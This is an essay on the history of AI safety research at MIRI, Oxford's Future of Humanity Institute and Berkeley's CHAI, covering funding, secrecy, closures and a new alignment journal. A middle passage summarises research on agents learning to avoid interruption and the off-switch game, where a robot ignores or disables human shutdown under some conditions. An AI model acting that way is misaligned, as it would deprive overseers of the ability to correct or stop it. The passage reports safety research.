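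These papers give the second prediction some support, because MIRI asked questions that few academics were asking and got answers that referees accepted. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which compared charities for donors, described MIRI's research as mathematics "unlikely to be produced by academics". But the papers count against premise 2, since reviewers at existing logic venues could judge them. They also don't address how to specify a good goal, the part of the problem with the fewest methods.

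Soares thought the publishable part of the work was not the valuable part. He complained that there was "no venue in AI" where a researcher could report becoming slightly less confused about something. Such an advance usually sounds obvious once stated, so it doesn't impress anyone. He apologised that the papers he had written for academics did a poor job of explaining what had confused him. This is the best first-hand evidence in MIRI's record for premise 2, though it comes from someone whose own papers had met a mixed reception.

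### Research in private

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme that relied more on engineering. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce the system's errors. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and it is hard to inspect. MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand from the start, and its staff wrote software to test their ideas.

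The following year, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release it. Soares said that explaining half-finished ideas took time researchers could spend on new ones, and that most outsiders got little from the explanations. He added that an insight about alignment might also help somebody build more powerful AI, and that nobody could reliably tell in advance which insights would. He also said researchers had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought because of this worry, and that they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings where they had promised not to share anything.

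He compared the work to Michael Faraday's investigations of electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He thought other scientists could skip Faraday's notes and wait for the equations. But Faraday published his findings for decades in the journal of the Royal Society, and Maxwell learned the subject by reading them, so the comparison doesn't support secrecy.

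Soares expected MIRI to find it substantially harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that the work deserved support. The last problem proved manageable. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), donors gave about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. This was the patient funding predicted in premise 4, and it went to research that hardly anyone outside MIRI could check.

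The secrecy also makes the second prediction difficult to test, since only the people doing the work could judge most of it. In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Two years later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the work had moved too slowly for a field that might be running out of time.

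MIRI's failure is only some evidence against premise 4, because its goal was extremely ambitious and nobody at a university reached it either. MIRI also said publicly that the work had failed and stopped doing it, which Vladimir_M, in his 2011 post on unsound fields, thought researchers at a dead end rarely do.

### From research to public warning

After two more years of looking for a better plan, MIRI changed its purpose. MIRI (2024) said alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most researchers were avoiding the central difficulties. Meanwhile, the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would now try to persuade governments to halt work on smarter-than-human AI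 by international agreement. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority".

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed and added a note to the announcement saying that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. She thought technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and she wanted to build more of an academic consensus about the risks. A reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and that this was too few to show the problem was hopeless. If that count is roughly right, MIRI's failure is better evidence about one group's approach than about independent institutes in general.

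The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such research to produce significant results in time. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, was still looking for funding in August. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the discussions leading to the team's departure, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year.

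This is a serious problem for premise 4. For years Demski was free from the pressure to publish, but he lost his post when the institute's leaders lost confidence in his subject. A tenured professor would probably have kept her post, though without tenure she might never have been able to start the work.

By the end of 2025 MIRI had about seven people working full-time on communication and a team studying how governments could enforce a halt, and it was doing only "a small amount" of technical alignment research. MIRI (2025) reported that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The institute expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. Its first fundraiser in six years aimed to raise $6 million. Supporters gave just over $1.8 million, which secured a $1.6 million matching grant. MIRI had said beforehand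 that it did not know how many of its earlier funders would pay for the new work.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford housed research on AI risk from 2005 at its Future of Humanity Institute. Over nineteen years, the institute produced hundreds of papers and held dozens of conferences and workshops, according to a summary of its final report (Sandberg, 2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. It also advised the British Parliament and the United Nations, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The Centre for the Governance of AI began there before becoming independent.

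Its most influential work on AI was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book brought together arguments about how a machine might surpass people and why its goals might be dangerous. Many of these arguments had first appeared in the institute's circle or on mailing lists. Kuhn associated long treatises of this kind, written for any interested reader, with fields that have no paradigm. A university employed Bostrom and Oxford University Press published the book, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the first prediction.

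The institute also worked on narrower problems. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published a paper on learning systems that people sometimes interrupt. Such a system may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its rewards. Armstrong and Orseau showed that one standard learning method does not have this fault and that a small change removes it from another. Referees at a leading AI conference accepted the paper. Armstrong was also a research associate of MIRI, so both MIRI and the universities can claim some credit for his work.

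The university's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the institute's explanation, "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The institute's final report described a "gradual suffocation", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. It also conceded that the institute might have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty.

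Oxford called the closure a difficult decision, thanked the staff, and said researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. It did not explain its reasons in detail, so the public record comes mostly from the institute's side, and Sandberg warned that his own report was neither unbiased nor complete. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. The episode may have damaged the institute's standing, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier.

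The closure gives the critics of academia some support, although none of their four complaints describes a dispute between a fast-growing centre and the department responsible for it. The institute had published plenty of papers and had donors, but the faculty would not let it raise more money. An independent institute avoids that kind of dispute, but Demski's experience shows that its researchers depend on their leaders' confidence instead.

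### The Berkeley centre and the off switch

Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He had been a professor there for decades, so tenure had long protected him. Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $5.5 million over five years.

One of its first projects was closely related to a problem Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had made little progress on in October 2013: how to design an agent with no reason to remove its own off switch. MIRI researchers and Armstrong had since described the problem in a workshop paper and shown why several obvious solutions fail. Russell and three colleagues, including his doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, turned it into a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.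 It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the action only if it is good for her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch.

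The robot's reason to wait for the person's decision depends on its own uncertainty and on her judgement. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. When e is above 40 percent, that is less than the 2 the robot gets by acting at once, so it would do better to ignore her. MIRI's researchers raised a related objection that a very capable system might learn so much about what people want that it no longer needed to consult them. It would then act on any mistake in how it had learned.

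This result agrees with the weaker form of the first prediction, because the Berkeley researchers took up the part of the problem that fitted game theory. But they had to work out that formulation themselves, which took much of the ingenuity. The result also resembles the institute's 2010 plan, since academics developed a problem that outsiders had described. Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT, and Steinhardt joined Berkeley's faculty in 2019. By then a young researcher could evidently work on the subject and still get an academic job, though these two cases don't show how many other careers it ended.

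### Leech's estimate

Most academics whose work might help with AI safety have never called it that. Gavin Leech tried to estimate their contribution in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). People in the effective altruism movement often justified working on AI risk by saying that hardly anybody else did, and Leech quoted a 2017 estimate by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He argued that academics in neighbouring areas had contributed at least as much, to within a factor of about ten, as the people working on it deliberately.

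An invented example shows how such an estimate works. Suppose 20,000 academics work in neighbouring areas, 5 percent of their work bears on safety, and that work is a tenth as useful as a dedicated researcher's. Their contribution then equals that of 100 dedicated researchers (20,000 × 0.05 × 0.1). If the share bearing on safety is only 1 percent, the total falls to 20. Nobody knows the right percentages, and Leech said he was confident that the contribution was notable but not that his figures were right.

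He also acknowledged that he had not tried to measure the quality of the research, and that one more academic might speed up AI in general more than AI safety. He had counted work that makes systems behave safely, but someone who wants a guarantee about what a system is aiming for would count much less of it. Readers who replied mostly accepted that academia was far larger than the dedicated groups and that some of its work was relevant. Several disputed the value of that work and said they would rather keep what the dedicated groups had produced in the previous ten years if they had to choose.

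This disagreement shows how much the first prediction depends on what counts as AI risk research. Universities were never neglecting it if it includes making present-day systems more reliable, but nearly all of them were if it includes only work on keeping a superhuman machine's goals fixed. Another essay on the forum, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, suggested a reason for this neglect, arguing that some extraordinary researchers already thought the problem was important but stayed away because it was not concrete enough. That agrees with the narrow form of premise 2, in which the obstacle is the lack of a well-defined question.

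### What else changed

Several things happened at about the same time as universities took an interest. From 2012 neural networks improved rapidly at recognising images. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the charity that distributed the money gave much of it to university researchers. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat a champion at the board game Go. These events were so close together that their timing can't show which of them caused the universities' interest.

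If progress in AI was the main reason academics took up AI risk, they may have been reasonable to wait, because there was little to experiment on in 2008 and much more ten years later. If money was the main reason, incentives did keep academics away, but a donor could have changed that without setting up an institute. If the outsiders' arguments made the subject respectable, MIRI achieved something its publication list doesn't show.

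Soares favoured the last explanation. He wrote that machine learning scientists began to take AI risk seriously only after the people warning about it had become less confused, and he conceded that before then, good scientists could tell that the concepts were incoherent. If so, some of the early neglect reflected academics' sound judgement rather than their incentives. But Soares was judging his own circle's influence, and he credited MIRI with contributing to the present understanding that AI accidents matter.

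Differences in funding also complicate any comparison of results. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million every year from 2019 to 2024, so in one year it spent about as much as the Berkeley centre's founding grant provided over five. But a university pays its professors' salaries and attracts doctoral students who would not have joined a small charity. Much of the most influential work came from neither MIRI nor the universities. While at OpenAI, for example, Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. The early argument was about universities and independent institutes, with little mention of companies.

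### The field in 2025 and 2026

Universities, companies, charities and government institutes now all publish research on AI safety, and many researchers belong to more than one. The boards of a new journal on the subject include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, a former MIRI research associate, and people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One adviser, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, won a 2026 Fields Medal and is both a professor at the University of Toronto and a member of OpenAI's safety team. An editor, Daniel Murfet, left a permanent post at the University of Melbourne for a nonprofit. Researchers can now work on AI safety and have respectable careers, though some still prefer to work outside universities.

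Governments have also begun to fund the field. The British government launched the Alignment Project in 2025 through its UK AI Security Institute, with support from other governments, companies and charities. In the first round, it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, up to £1 million each. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The funded projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. A separate British programme offered grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and public services from AI risks. It received over 300 applications and funded 20, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

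So many applications are what one would expect if a lack of money had been keeping researchers away, which is the complaint about the choice of problem. They also contradict the claim that such research can't be done in universities, although not all the applicants were academics and some may have relabelled work they were already doing. Fewer than one application in ten succeeded, so reviewers again have to decide which unusual ideas are worth funding. The project's expert advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Nobody yet knows whether such a board will choose bolder projects than the judges in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment.

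Publishing alignment research is still difficult. NeurIPS received about 1,700 submissions in 2014 and more than 21,000 in 2025, so it needs far more referees, and few of them know anything about alignment theory. Workshops are easier to get into, but the founders of the new Alignment Journal argue that they select papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and do not provide the formal publications that careers require. They say papers appear quickly on online forums, but only the most popular get close attention from experts, who receive no academic credit for it.

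The Alignment Journal plans to pay its referees and to have them write a summary of each paper for other readers. Its scope includes decision theory and agent foundations. According to the journal, a paper should make a claim that would still matter if any particular AI model or benchmark disappeared. It accepts failed attempts if the author can explain the failure, and it accepts work that brings earlier ideas together, even if it is not strictly new. This is close to the venue that Soares said did not exist in 2018. Charitable funds paid for the journal's first year, so something academics lacked is again coming from outside the university system.

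The editors want to keep the standards that make academics trust a journal. In an online discussion, Jess Riedel, one of the two managing editors, was cautious about including philosophical work because the boundaries of alignment are disputed and even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal. The journal has begun by inviting selected authors and plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.
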